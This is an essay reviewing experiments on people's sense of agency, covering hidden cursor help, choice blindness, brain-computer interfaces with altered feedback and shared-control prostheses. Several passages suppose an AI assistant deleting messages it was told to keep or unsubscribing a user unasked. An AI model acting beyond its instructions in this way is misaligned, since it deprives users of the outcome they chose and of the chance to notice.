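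Wen and colleagues explain this as an inference from success. When the dot got there quickly, the students concluded that they must have been controlling it. The statistical analysis fits this explanation, since help was related to felt control only through better performance. At a delay of 100 milliseconds, the students could still connect each key press with what the dot did, and help improved neither their times nor their ratings. The delay also affected felt control separately from performance. With help at 400 milliseconds, students performed about as well as they did without help at 100, or better, but they still felt less control. *Divided Attention and Processes Underlying Sense of Agency* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2016) links the inference from success to actions that have a clear goal.

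The program helped the students get the dot into the square, as they wanted, and most of the commands it ignored were mistakes, so they were arguably right to feel in control. But the program had no information about why a student pressed a key. If she had wanted to take a longer route, it would have ignored her commands in the same way, and the dot would still have reached the square quickly.

A good-looking result can therefore hide a machine's failure to follow instructions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to clear old newsletters from her inbox but keep one sender's messages. If the assistant clears those too, she may still see a tidy inbox and feel that it did as she asked. This is an inference from a small steering experiment in which each trial took seconds. The longest delay Wen and colleagues tested was 700 milliseconds. AI agents typically take much longer to respond, which would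 make it even harder to connect an instruction with its effect.

### Monitoring the movement and monitoring the outcome

Other experiments conflict with the conclusion these results might suggest, that people monitor what they achieve and pay little attention to what they did. In 2007, Janet Metcalfe and Matthew Greene had players use a mouse to catch falling letters. They sometimes made the cursor jittery and sometimes counted near misses as catches. Wen and colleagues cite the study as evidence that better scores make players feel more in control, even when they know that the help came from outside. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that players relied more on whether the cursor followed their movements. Both could be true, but jittering the cursor and counting near misses are such different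 changes that it's hard to say which mattered more.

Charalampaki and colleagues tried to make a fairer comparison with a control-detection task, in which people identify the event they controlled. Their answers can be marked right or wrong, unlike ratings of felt control. Forty participants moved a hidden lever to swing a virtual ball around a pole and hit a target. They threw twice in each trial, and the computer altered what they saw of one throw, either by displaying the lever at the wrong angle or by showing the ball taking a different path to the same result. Participants chose the throw they had felt more control over and rated their confidence in that choice. The researchers adjusted the size of the alterations to keep accuracy at about 71%.

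This allowed them to measure how well people knew when their own judgements of control were right:

metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ ÷ d′

Here d′ measures how well a participant told the two throws apart, and meta-d′ measures how well her confidence separated her right answers from her wrong ones. A ratio of meta-d′ to d′ of 1 would mean that her confidence reflected all the information behind her choices. The average ratio was practically the same for altered movements (0.84) and altered ball paths (0.82).

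However, participants who scored well on movements didn't reliably score well on outcomes, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.06. Brain recordings also differed between the two kinds of trial. Charalampaki and colleagues cautiously suggest that people monitor movements and outcomes through separate processes. With 40 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.36, so the two processes may still overlap.

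The experiment can't show which kind of change people would miss more often in ordinary life, because the researchers made both equally hard to detect. "Outcome" here means the path of the ball, and participants never judged whether they had got what they wanted. The analysis left out trials in which the two throws ended differently.

A study in Veillette's dissertation found that such judgements were related to people's general beliefs about how much control they have over their actions, but the relationship depended on metacognition, meaning how well people could assess their own judgements. If that holds more widely, sensing a loss of control may do little to change what a person believes unless she is also aware of having sensed it.

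### Choice blindness

People in the steering and drawing tasks could compare what they saw with what their hands were doing, but people making a choice can only compare what they receive with what they remember wanting.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

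Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps immediately, or 13%. Counting the swaps they mentioned later, they caught no more than 26%. Even that figure overstates how often an unsuspecting person would notice, because people became more watchful after catching one swap. Participants caught somewhat more swaps when they had extra time to choose, but not when the faces were less similar.

Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as detailed, emotional and certain as those for faces that had not been swapped. Some participants praised a feature that only the face they had rejected had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so they still had some trace of their first intention. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

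In 2010, the same research group extended the trick to tastes and smells. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Other researchers have found higher rates, especially when they also ask people afterwards. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* repeated the face task on a computer in Singapore. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* switched the person participants had picked out in an eyewitness task. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* changed people's earlier ratings. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* compared neutral faces with sad ones. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) used colour photographs in one experiment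 and faces in another.

| What the researchers changed | People | Reported at once | Reported at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen face, by card trick (2005) | 120 | 13% | 26% at most |
| Chosen face, on a computer in Singapore | – | 16.9% | – |
| Eyewitness identification | 119 | 18.9% | 60.9% |
| Own ratings | 88 | – | 40.5% |
| Chosen face, neutral expression | 60 | – | 34.4% |
| Chosen face, sad expression | 60 | – | 17.8% |
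| Chosen colour photograph (Grassi) | 41 | 56.4% | 92.1% |
| Chosen face, on a computer (Grassi) | 23 | 59.8% | 71.7% |

The difference between the last two columns might mean people notice a swap but keep quiet. Grassi and colleagues designed their study to test this. After choosing between two pictures on a computer, participants saw one of them for five seconds and then explained why they had chosen it. In 8 of the 30 trials, this was the picture they had rejected. At the end, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

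With colour photographs, participants picked out 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned at the time, and wrongly picked only about 3% of the unaltered pairs. Ten of the 41 had never mentioned a swap, and nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Other participants assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had a fault. This is strong evidence that many of them had noticed the change.

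The evidence for faces is weaker. Participants later picked out only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. They may have missed the rest, but they may also have noticed and then forgotten them, since they failed to pick out nearly half of the swaps they had reported aloud.

Grassi and colleagues also found that participants' pupils widened after swaps they didn't mention, and interpreted this as surprise. An earlier study attributed the same reaction to mental effort without awareness. Pupil widening alone can't show which interpretation is right, because a bodily reaction to an error doesn't prove that the person knows about it. Logan and Crump's typists, for example, slowed down after mistakes for which they took no blame.

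### Deciding whose mistake it was

A person who receives the wrong picture has to decide whether she or the experimenter made a mistake. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues varied how likely an experimenter's mistake seemed. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer and could press a button marked "I chose the other card". Partway through, some saw a fake Windows error, which an actor playing the experimenter fixed either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills.

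At the next swap, 44% of those who had met the incompetent experimenter pressed the button, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the final swap, the difference was no longer clear. In a second experiment, with 41 students, a supposed fellow participant talked about the laboratory in the waiting room. Of the students who heard that it was unreliable, 25% reported the first swap, compared with none of those who heard that it was professional. A third experiment, with 442 people online, varied only a welcome message and also found a difference at the first swap.

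Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a faint error signal, and that people report the swap only if the signal passes a threshold. Doubts about the experimenter lower the threshold. But in the second and third experiments, the doubtful groups also reported slightly more swaps that hadn't happened.

If the same applies to AI assistants, a user who trusts a polished and usually reliable one may blame a mismatch on her own mistake. Unlike the people in these experiments, she can usually scroll up and read what she asked for, but she would first have to suspect that something was wrong. She may also come to prefer what she received. In the Singapore study, people's preferences moved towards the faces they had been led to believe they had chosen, although the change lasted only minutes and was gone days or weeks later.

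Personal importance doesn't guarantee detection either. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed about 10% of changes immediately, whether or not the choice was relevant to them. Grassi and colleagues likewise found no improvement in detection when they offered people a chance to win money. But they cite other research in which people caught nearly all the changes to their answers about their misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their choice.

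Johansson and colleagues were sure that most people would spot the swaps if asked to look for them. A general warning seems to help much less. In the eyewitness study, telling participants that errors might occur made them notice changes sooner, but not more often. Many AI assistants carry a similar warning that they can make mistakes, which also gives users no idea where to look.

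## Brain-computer interfaces that carry out the wrong movement

People whose drawn lines were secretly tilted still moved their own hands, and their muscles and joints gave them some information about where those hands went. A brain-computer interface, also called a brain-machine interface, often takes that information away. It works in a repeating loop:

1. *Attempt.* The user tries to make a movement, or imagines making it.
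2. *Recording.* Electrodes pick up the resulting brain activity. Some sit on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG), and others sit inside the brain.
3. *Decoder.* A program trained on the user's earlier recordings estimates which movement she is attempting.
4. *Device.* A cursor, a robotic hand or the user's own paralysed hand carries out the decoder's estimate.
5. *Feedback.* She sees or feels the result and adjusts her next attempt.

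Suppose she tries to open the hand and it closes. She may have imagined the movement badly, the decoder may have misread a clear signal, the device may have carried out the wrong command, or the display may have shown a correct movement late or wrongly. She sees the same closed hand in each case, and she can't inspect her own brain activity to find out which one happened.

The designers often don't know either. Ziadeh, Gulyas and colleagues (2021), in *Mine Works Better*, note that a low recognition rate can come from the decoding software or from the user's difficulty in imagining movements, a skill that people have to learn. In the studies of stroke patients that they cite, interfaces recognised roughly 50% to 85% of attempts. People who get used to such failures have less reason to find any particular one suspicious.

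### A hand that does the opposite

In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) studied a man in his twenties with paralysis affecting all four limbs after a diving accident. Surgeons had implanted 96 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls the right hand. He had already spent more than 800 hours in research with the interface.

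The decoder scored five possibilities ten times a second: opening the hand, closing it, straightening the thumb, bending the thumb, and rest. If any movement scored above zero, the decoder selected the one with the highest score. A sleeve of electrodes around the participant's forearm could then stimulate the muscles to produce that movement. A screen hid his real arm and displayed a life-size virtual hand in the same place.

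In each trial, the participant heard which movement to make, waited for the word "go" and attempted it for four seconds. He then answered yes or no when asked whether he had generated the movement, a judgement of agency, and rated his confidence from 0 to 100. On half of the trials, the researchers secretly replaced the movement with its opposite. When only the virtual hand moved, he said he had generated 93.8% of matching movements and 5.2% of opposite ones. When only his muscles moved, the figures were 97.5% and 8.8%.

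A third experiment set the two kinds of feedback independently:

| Virtual hand he saw | Muscle movement he felt | Answered "yes" | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Matching | 100% | 84 |
| Opposite | Matching | 68.9% | 59 |
| Matching | Opposite | 52.2% | 55 |
| Opposite | Opposite | 7.6% | 72 |

He rejected more than nine in ten movements when both his muscles and the virtual hand did the opposite of what he had attempted. When the two disagreed, he relied more on what he felt than on what he saw. But sight still mattered a good deal, since he accepted about half of the movements in which the virtual hand did what he wanted and his muscles did the opposite. He was also less confident in these mixed cases. This fits the idea that the brain weighs several cues to agency.

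Each error was the opposite of the intended movement, with the hand closing instead of opening or the thumb bending instead of straightening, so the results don't show whether he would have noticed a slightly wrong grip. Serino and colleagues also analysed only trials in which the decoder had recognised the right movement for at least 0.6 seconds, so every error came from the feedback rather than the decoder. They left out one session because he kept reporting trouble with the interface and a lack of control. That session might have shown more about how a user experiences a real malfunction.

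His injury complicates the comparison between sight and feeling. He couldn't reliably sense the position of his fingers, yet outside the experiment he could identify the stimulated movements without looking, perhaps because he had learned which skin sensations went with each one. An uninjured person, or a user with a different injury, might weigh sight and feeling differently.

### What the motor cortex encoded

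The implant also recorded how the man's brain responded to the wrong movements. Before the feedback began, the pattern of activity in his motor cortex depended on the movement he intended. After his muscles moved, it came to resemble the pattern for the movement they had made. Seeing the virtual hand move did not have this effect, although activity there did differ between matching and opposite visual feedback. That difference appeared about 400 milliseconds or more after the decoder first detected the attempt, compared with about 200 milliseconds for muscle feedback.

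When the participant's muscles made the opposite of the movement he intended, the decoder's score for the intended movement fell and its score for the opposite movement rose. A wrong movement can therefore weaken the signal the interface needs to correct it. It also makes brain activity recorded after the movement a less reliable guide to what the user wanted.

Activity in the motor cortex also differed depending on whether he said yes or no. Much of this difference could reflect the feedback, since matching movements usually got a yes. Serino and colleagues therefore combined his answers and confidence into one score and removed the effects of feedback and movement type. The combined electrical activity of nearby neurons still predicted the score, but explained at most 3% of its variation. The motor cortex seems to carry some information about felt agency itself, but this result gives no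 basis for reading a user's sense of control from motor cortex activity.

### The moment before the movement

When sight and feeling disagreed, the man could answer yes on one trial and no on the next to the same combination of feedback. Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, returned to these trials to find out why. They examined a rhythm in his motor cortex that repeated about eight times a second, focusing on its phase, the point the wave has reached in its cycle.

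About a quarter of a second before the movement, the phase on trials answered "yes" tended to be opposite to the phase on trials answered "no". A full cycle at 8 Hz takes 125 milliseconds, so opposite phases are only about 60 milliseconds apart. The strength of the rhythm made no clear difference. The pattern was similar whichever source of feedback was wrong.

In a second experiment, the man used a clock to judge when his hand had moved. He judged that movements he had triggered through the interface happened about 500 milliseconds earlier than they did, and that movements the stimulator made at random happened about 380 milliseconds earlier. Among the movements he had triggered, those he placed earliest tended to follow the same phase as his yes answers. Bertoni and colleagues treat this shift as an implicit sign of agency, an interpretation open to the same doubts as intentional binding.

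These results all came from one man with an implant, so the researchers also tested 30 healthy volunteers wearing EEG caps. The volunteers imagined closing a hand, watched a virtual hand close and rated their agency from 1 to 9. Their ratings were also related to the phase of a similar rhythm before the movement, both in the motor cortex and in the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements. The same relationship appeared in ten other people, who lifted a real finger and saw a virtual one move after a delay.

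The phase came before any feedback, so it can't have been a reaction to a wrong movement. Whether someone accepts an ambiguous movement as their own may therefore depend partly on the state of their brain just before it happens. The evidence is a correlation, because nobody changed the rhythm to see whether the answers changed. When sight and feeling agreed, the feedback accounted for almost all the man's answers.

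### When an alteration corrects the movement

Serino and colleagues used alterations that made a correctly decoded movement wrong. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) studied both this kind of alteration and the kind that makes a badly controlled movement right. Fifteen healthy people wore EEG caps and imagined clasping their left or right hand to move a cursor in that direction. After each trial, they answered yes or no when asked whether they had felt in control of the cursor.

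In the first of two studies, with eight people, the program delayed the cursor by up to 3.75 seconds and reversed its direction on half the trials. When the direction was normal, people said yes on 84% of trials with no added delay and 58% with the longest delay. When it was reversed, they said yes on only 20% to 34%. In the second study, with seven people, delays of up to one second made no clear difference. Evans and colleagues contrast this with bodily movements, for which delays of 150 to 300 milliseconds can weaken the sense of agency. They suggest that users of an EEG interface tolerate longer delays because the interface is already slow and unreliable.

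So far, the results fit the comparator model. But the decoder didn't always detect the direction people were asked to imagine. When it was mostly wrong and the program reversed its output, the cursor mostly moved the right way. For example, if the decoder picked the requested direction 30% of the time on a reversed trial with no delay, the cursor moved in that direction about 70% of the time.

People tended to feel in control on such trials. Their answers depended on how often the cursor moved as requested, and were evenly split between yes and no when it did so about 62% to 68% of the time. The relationship was similar whether the direction was normal or reversed. After Evans and colleagues accounted for the cursor's movement, the decoder's performance explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation in people's answers. A larger discrepancy between the decoded signal and the cursor could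 therefore increase felt agency if it brought the cursor closer to the goal.

On some trials, the cursor moved at random, with no connection to brain activity. People still said yes to 39% of these trials on average, though individuals varied widely. They were again more likely to say yes when the cursor happened to go the right way.

Sight may have dominated here because the participants had little other information. They kept their hands still and were new to the interface, while the man with the implant was an expert who could also feel his muscles move. The experiment was small, and the curves relating agency to the cursor's movement pooled trials from different people. Success was also measured against the cued direction, so a participant who imagined moving the wrong hand would be counted as having intended to move the cued one.

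### Accuracy, fatigue and missing bodily feedback

Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, found that people can to some extent tell a good decoder from a bad one. People might be unable to do this if they judged control by what they see. In the study, healthy volunteers imagined moving their right hand, and when the decoder detected this, a robotic hand pressed a key that produced a tone. The volunteers rated from 0 to 10 to what extent the robotic hand had moved according to their own will.

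People with more accurate decoders gave higher ratings, although the researchers never told them their scores. Accuracy explained roughly a fifth of the differences in ratings in the first study, of 27 people, and about a tenth in the second, of 30 new volunteers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the cursor results. Evans and colleagues separated what the decoder detected from what people saw, whereas Caspar and colleagues didn't alter the feedback, so people with an accurate decoder would usually have seen the hand move at the right moment.

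The robotic hand gave its users no sensation of pressing the key. To test whether this weakened the feeling of agency, Caspar and colleagues asked people in the first study to estimate the interval between the key press and the tone, both when they pressed the key with their own finger and when they used the robotic hand. The average estimates didn't differ, and in a Bayesian analysis the data were about five times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one.

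That average combined two opposite effects. At the shortest interval, people gave lower estimates with their own finger (210 milliseconds) than with the robotic hand (290), which would normally count as stronger agency. At the longest interval, they gave lower estimates with the robotic hand (541) than with their own finger (624). The study also had no condition in which the key press was involuntary, so equal averages can't show that people felt strong agency in either case. It found no overall loss of agency from missing bodily feedback, but its method may have been unable to detect one.

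Other research suggests why seeing a movement might be enough. *Synchronous motor imagery and visual feedback of finger movement* reports that people could feel agency over a rubber hand when they imagined a movement and saw the hand make it at the same time. Imagining a movement may produce a prediction of its results, which the person can compare with what she sees. Still, the muscle feedback in the implant study strongly affected the man's answers. Martín Muñoz, Berberich and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency* that assistive devices should supply artificial sensations so that users can properly experience agency.

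Using the interface was also tiring. In Caspar and colleagues' first study, people rated their mental fatigue at 6.1 out of 10 after using the robotic hand and 3.1 after using their own finger, but they always used the robotic hand second. In the second study, people did only the robotic task, on two consecutive days. They gave slightly longer interval estimates on trials when they found the hand harder to move or felt less in control of it, but the correlations were very weak (0.06 for difficulty and −0.11 for control). On the second day, decoder accuracy rose from 59% to 62% and the task was less tiring, but people felt no more in control than on the first.

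### Feeling control without having it

In *BCI and a User's Judgment of Agency*, Vlek, van Acken and colleagues discuss two ways a user could misjudge her part in an action. She could have an illusion of control, or she could experience an automatism, in which she causes an action without feeling that she did. Researchers have produced the illusion of control with sham feedback, which doesn't depend on the user's current brain activity.

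Bashford and Mehring (2016), in *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand*, fitted 36 people with EEG caps and projected a virtual third hand onto the table between their real ones. They told participants that imagining the hand closing would make it close, but the EEG was not connected to the hand. The hand closed on a random 80% of the trials in which it was supposed to close.

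Participants then rated whether they had controlled the hand, on a seven-step scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The median answer was one step below strong agreement. Seven of the 36 gave a neutral or negative answer, and the researchers suggest that some of them may have realised that the hand wasn't responding to their thoughts. Eight people returned for a session in which they knew they had no control. They imagined the same movement and saw the hand close, but none of them reported feeling control. People's beliefs about the system therefore made a large difference. The failures on 20% of trials may have helped the deception, because real interfaces also fail.

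Few people would have used a genuine interface to compare it with. Braun, Emkes and colleagues (2016), in *Embodied neurofeedback with an anthropomorphic robotic hand*, gave 21 people both real and sham control of a robotic hand. The sham condition replayed feedback from the same person's earlier session with real control. Agency ratings, again from −3 to +3, averaged 1.59 with real control and 0.78 with sham. This difference could plausibly be due to chance.

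Afterwards, the researchers revealed that one condition had been a sham and asked participants which one, and 14 of the 21 answered correctly. If all 21 had guessed, the chance of 14 or more being right would be about 9%, so this is only weak evidence that people could tell the difference. The task also made it hard to tell, because even with real control, the robotic hand moved after five seconds if the decoder hadn't detected anything. The only sign of control was how soon the hand moved.

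In a third condition, people had real control of the robotic hand, but it pointed towards them, as if it belonged to somebody sitting opposite. Their average agency rating was −0.35, lower than for a sham hand that was lined up with their own.

### Successes the user did not cause

Some designers deliberately add false successes. In *Modulating Frustration and Agency Using Fabricated Input for Motor Imagery BCIs*, Hougaard, Knoche and colleagues (2022) wanted to make stroke rehabilitation less frustrating, because patients who keep failing may stop training. In one of their games, the player imagined a movement to make a kiwi jump over an obstacle. On some trials, the program made the kiwi jump at a random moment between 1.1 and 4.9 seconds into the player's turn, whether or not it had detected an attempt.

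For such help to be convincing, the success has to come soon after the user tries and match what she was trying to do, and she must see no other likely cause. A game can meet all three conditions if everyone knows when to try and what should happen.

Sixteen healthy people played with a real EEG interface. Thirteen stroke patients used a system that detected their blinks with an eye-tracker, which gave the researchers an accurate record of each attempt. Both groups felt more in control and less frustrated as the share of successes increased, including fake successes generated by the program. The patients reacted less strongly. Ziadeh and colleagues describe a similar effect in a study by Alimardani and colleagues, in which people controlled a robotic body. Ratings of agency averaged 3.1 out of 7 when genuine control produced an 80% success rate, and 4.6 when sham feedback raised the rate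 to 90%.

False successes can also interfere with learning. Hougaard and colleagues cite research in which overly positive feedback improved the performance of people whose interface recognised fewer than 65% of their attempts, but made better performers worse. A good performer who gets credit for a poor attempt loses the information she needs to correct it.

These studies measured felt agency, and only Braun and colleagues' final question asked people to identify what the machine had done. When the man with the implant answered "no", he meant that he didn't feel responsible for the movement. We can't tell from that answer whether he blamed himself, the decoder or the stimulator. With that limit, the evidence suggests that people readily reject a movement that is plainly the opposite of what they wanted if they can see or feel it immediately, but are much less likely to reject one that serves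 their goal, even when they didn't cause it.

If users of AI assistants respond in the same way, they will object more readily to a visibly wrong result than to a useful step they never requested. For example, someone who asks an assistant to archive her old newsletters might be pleased that new ones have stopped arriving, and not ask whether the assistant unsubscribed her. This prediction is an inference from tasks that lasted a few seconds, in which people knew exactly which movement to expect.

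## Prostheses and interfaces that share control with the user

A basic brain-computer interface is designed to reproduce whatever movement the user attempts. Many newer devices use shared control, which means they also infer her goal, such as picking up a particular cup, and add movements of their own to help her reach it. These devices can make a new kind of error, in which they decode her movement correctly but help her towards the wrong goal.

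### How much each side contributes

Engineers often combine the two commands as a weighted average:

executed command = (1 − a) × user's command + a × machine's command

The weight a runs from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the machine does.

Suppose a woman using a robotic arm wants the mug on her left and steers the hand towards it at 10 centimetres a second. The machine wrongly infers that she wants the phone on her right, and commands the same speed in the opposite direction. If the machine's weight, a, is 0.3, the hand moves towards the mug at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 centimetres a second. The table gives the hand's speed for other weights, and its speed if she responds by steering at 20 centimetres a second, the maximum the interface accepts. A minus sign means the hand moves towards the phone.

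| Weight a | Speed towards the mug (cm/s) | Speed if she pushes harder (cm/s) | What she would probably notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 | 18.5 | Nothing |
| 0.3 | 4 | 11 | The hand drags |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | The hand stalls |
| 0.8 | −6 | −4 | The hand goes to the phone |

At the lowest weight, she loses 1 centimetre a second, which is easy to miss if the interface is already a little erratic. In the middle of the range, the drag is a useful warning, and she can still reach the mug by pushing harder. She can override the machine only while (1 − a) times her strongest command exceeds a times the machine's command, which here requires a to be below two-thirds.

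A large weight doesn't guarantee that she will notice, because noticing also depends on how far apart the two goals are. Suppose her mug and a colleague's are 20 degrees apart as seen from the hand, and the machine picks the colleague's. With a = 0.5 and equal speeds, the hand sets off 10 degrees from the direction she intended. People in the line-drawing experiment corrected a tilt of that size without realising how far their hands had strayed. She might do the same, pick up her own mug and never learn that the machine was aiming for the other one. With a = 0.9, the hand would head almost straight for the colleague's mug, and if the two mugs looked alike, she might not see anything wrong.

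Designers often let the balance of control between user and machine change during a task. In *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, two people with paralysis in all four limbs moved objects with a robotic arm, and the machine helped to position the hand as it neared an object they seemed to want. With this help, both were more successful, and their movements were more accurate and less difficult. *One Body, Two Minds* (Koczy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a wearable robotic hand that acts with a good deal of autonomy while it and the user search for an object and grasp it, after which the user takes the lead.

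A changing weight could make a wrong inference harder to catch. The hand may move as the user intends across most of the table and depart from her intention only in the last few centimetres, when she has little time to react.

### An AI copilot for a robotic arm

In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Kao and colleagues (2025) added this kind of help to an interface that reads brain activity through an EEG cap. They tested it with three people without motor impairments and a man paralysed from the waist down. Participants moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for half a second, and in another task used a robotic arm to move four blocks to marked positions on a table.

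All four participants finished both tasks faster with the AI, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), a news release from the researchers' engineering school. The paralysed man moved the four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and couldn't complete the task without it. His performance improved almost fourfold, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*.

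The supplement to the study also gives results for a simpler task, in which participants had to pick up one block and place it on one target:

| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Man with paralysis | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant 1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant 2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Unimpaired participant 3 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

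Together, the participants succeeded on 22% of trials without the copilot and 65% with it.

The arm's copilot used a camera to locate the blocks and targets. Whenever the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of the centre of an available one, it picked up or put down a block automatically. In the formula, *a* jumped to 1 instead of increasing smoothly. Neighbouring blocks were 12 to 14 centimetres apart, so the arm was never within range of two at once. A hand that grabs whatever it comes close to would make more mistakes on a crowded kitchen counter.

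Even on the tidy table, the copilot sometimes inferred the wrong goal. In four of the paralysed man's seven attempts at the longer task, it also took into account which way he was steering. During those attempts, the arm once picked up the wrong block and twice failed to put a block down on a target it had reached.

Lee and colleagues measured such mistakes only indirectly. They compared the requested sequence of actions with the actual one, and counted how many actions they would have to insert, delete or replace to make the two match. Picking up a wrong block adds to this count whether the user, the decoder or the copilot caused the mistake. The supplement contains no ratings of agency, so it doesn't show whether the man felt he had picked up the wrong block himself.

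### A bionic hand that sets its own grip

Marshall Trout, Jacob George and colleagues at the University of Utah divided the work differently, letting the user of their bionic hand decide when to grasp while the machine controls how the fingers move. They fitted a commercial hand with fingertips that sense both pressure and the distance to a nearby object (University of Utah, 2025). A neural network uses the distance readings to move each finger into position. The machine begins to help when it detects a tiny twitch in a muscle that would normally close the hand.

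Four people who had lost a hand tried to pick up a cup and pretend to drink from it. Trout says in Michigan Public's *Amputees often feel disconnected from their bionic hands* (2025) that they could do this "very reliably" with shared control, but crushed or dropped the cup every time without it. A Nature Asia press summary (2025) adds that users reported less mental effort and no extra physical effort with shared control, and that long-term use still needs testing.

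These accounts mention neither agency ratings nor a test in which the hand misread what the user wanted. That could happen if a stray twitch started a grasp, or if the user wanted to squeeze a sponge and the machine chose a gentle grip. The team considered this problem and shared control partly because a user may want to hold an object differently from the way the network has chosen, or may want to drop it.

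"What we don't want is the user fighting the machine for control," Trout says. Such a fight is a nuisance when the machine has inferred the right goal, but when it has inferred the wrong one, the resistance may be the user's earliest sign of the mistake. A hand designed to feel effortless in both cases would remove that sign.

George also says in the Michigan Public report that people dislike robotic hands that outperform a human user, because the device feels foreign and out of their control. This seems to conflict with the steering experiment in which hidden help made students feel more in control, but the kind of help may explain the difference. The steering program only dropped some of the students' commands, while a highly automatic hand makes movements that its user never asked for. The evidence from the steering experiment is also stronger, because the students rated their control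 after each trial, while George was describing a general reaction in an interview.

### What users can feel

Prosthesis researchers often study agency as part of embodiment, the experience of a device as part of one's own body, which also includes ownership, the feeling that the hand is one's own. The systematic review *Prosthetic embodiment* explains agency with the comparator model and includes a proposal by Martel and colleagues that the model's predictions also interact with the brain's internal map of the body. Most artificial hands provide little sensory feedback for the brain to compare with its prediction.

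How much a user can feel depends on the type of device. *Gaze strategy and sense of ownership in learning prosthetic control* compares two common types. In a body-powered prosthesis, shoulder movements pull a cable that works a hook or hand, so the user can sense what it is doing through her own muscles and joints. This may make the device feel more like hers. A myoelectric prosthesis uses motors controlled by electrical signals from the remaining muscles. It gives little sensation, and users spend a long time looking at the hand while they work. If the hand loosens its grip when the user looks away, she may not notice until she hears the object fall.

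When an object starts to slip from a natural hand, reflexes can begin to tighten the grip in as little as 50 milliseconds, according to *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*. Prosthesis users depend more on vision and deliberate thought, which slows their reactions and adds to their mental effort. One remedy is a robotic reflex that catches the object without waiting for a command. People's own hands already make automatic corrections, so this help need not feel like a loss of control.

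Another remedy is artificial sensation. In *Osseoperceptive EMG Feedback Improves Grasp Force Control in Myoelectric Prosthetic Hands*, Blanco‐Diaz, Dosen and Cappello (2026) used a small transducer on the elbow to send vibration, sound or both through the bone. The signal reflected users' muscle activity, which helped them predict how hard the hand would grip. Thirteen people without disabilities and one person with an amputation took part.

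Under shared control, however, muscle activity is only part of the command. A user could feel that she was asking for a light grip while the machine squeezed harder, and she would need feedback about the result to notice. The pressure sensors in the Utah hand can provide that feedback by letting her know how firmly the hand is holding an object.

When a machine moves a person's arm, the person can detect its mistakes by touch alone. In *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction*, participants wore an orthosis (a powered arm brace) that sometimes behaved wrongly, and they detected 98.82% of the errors this way. They felt the errors on their own bodies, and in at least part of the experiment they had to respond to each one, so they had good reason to pay attention.

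### Reading the user's reaction

Correcting an error through the same unreliable interface that made it can be slow and tiring, so some researchers are trying to build devices that detect the user's reaction to an error and correct it for her. They look for an error-related potential, a brain signal that follows an error a person makes or observes. When a person makes the error herself, such as by pressing the wrong key, the signal typically begins within about 100 milliseconds. When a device makes the error, the main waves usually appear about 200 to 500 milliseconds after the person sees the result.

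Brain recordings from the scalp are noisy, so researchers often average many trials to see an error signal clearly. But a device that corrects errors has to recognise the signal from a single trial. The 2014 review *Errare machinale est* concludes that this is possible and describes three uses. The system can stop a wrong command before it finishes, reverse it afterwards, or recalibrate itself to make the error less likely to recur.

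*Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* reports that the signal also appears when people watch an external system make a mistake, so they need not have moved or even given the command. Bertille Somon, Bruno Berberian and colleagues have recorded brain activity while people supervised a machine or another person, which is closer to delegation. Iwane and colleagues looked for the signal in people who judged a robotic arm only by subjective criteria. If the signal reliably follows departures from a personal preference, a system could use it even when an outside observer couldn't identify a mistake.

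Outcome errors and execution errors also produce different signals. Wallace and colleagues (2023) define outcome errors as failures to perform the task, and execution errors as movements that differ from what the person expected. A robotic hand that smoothly picks up the wrong cup makes an outcome error, while one that takes an unexpected route to the right cup makes an execution error.

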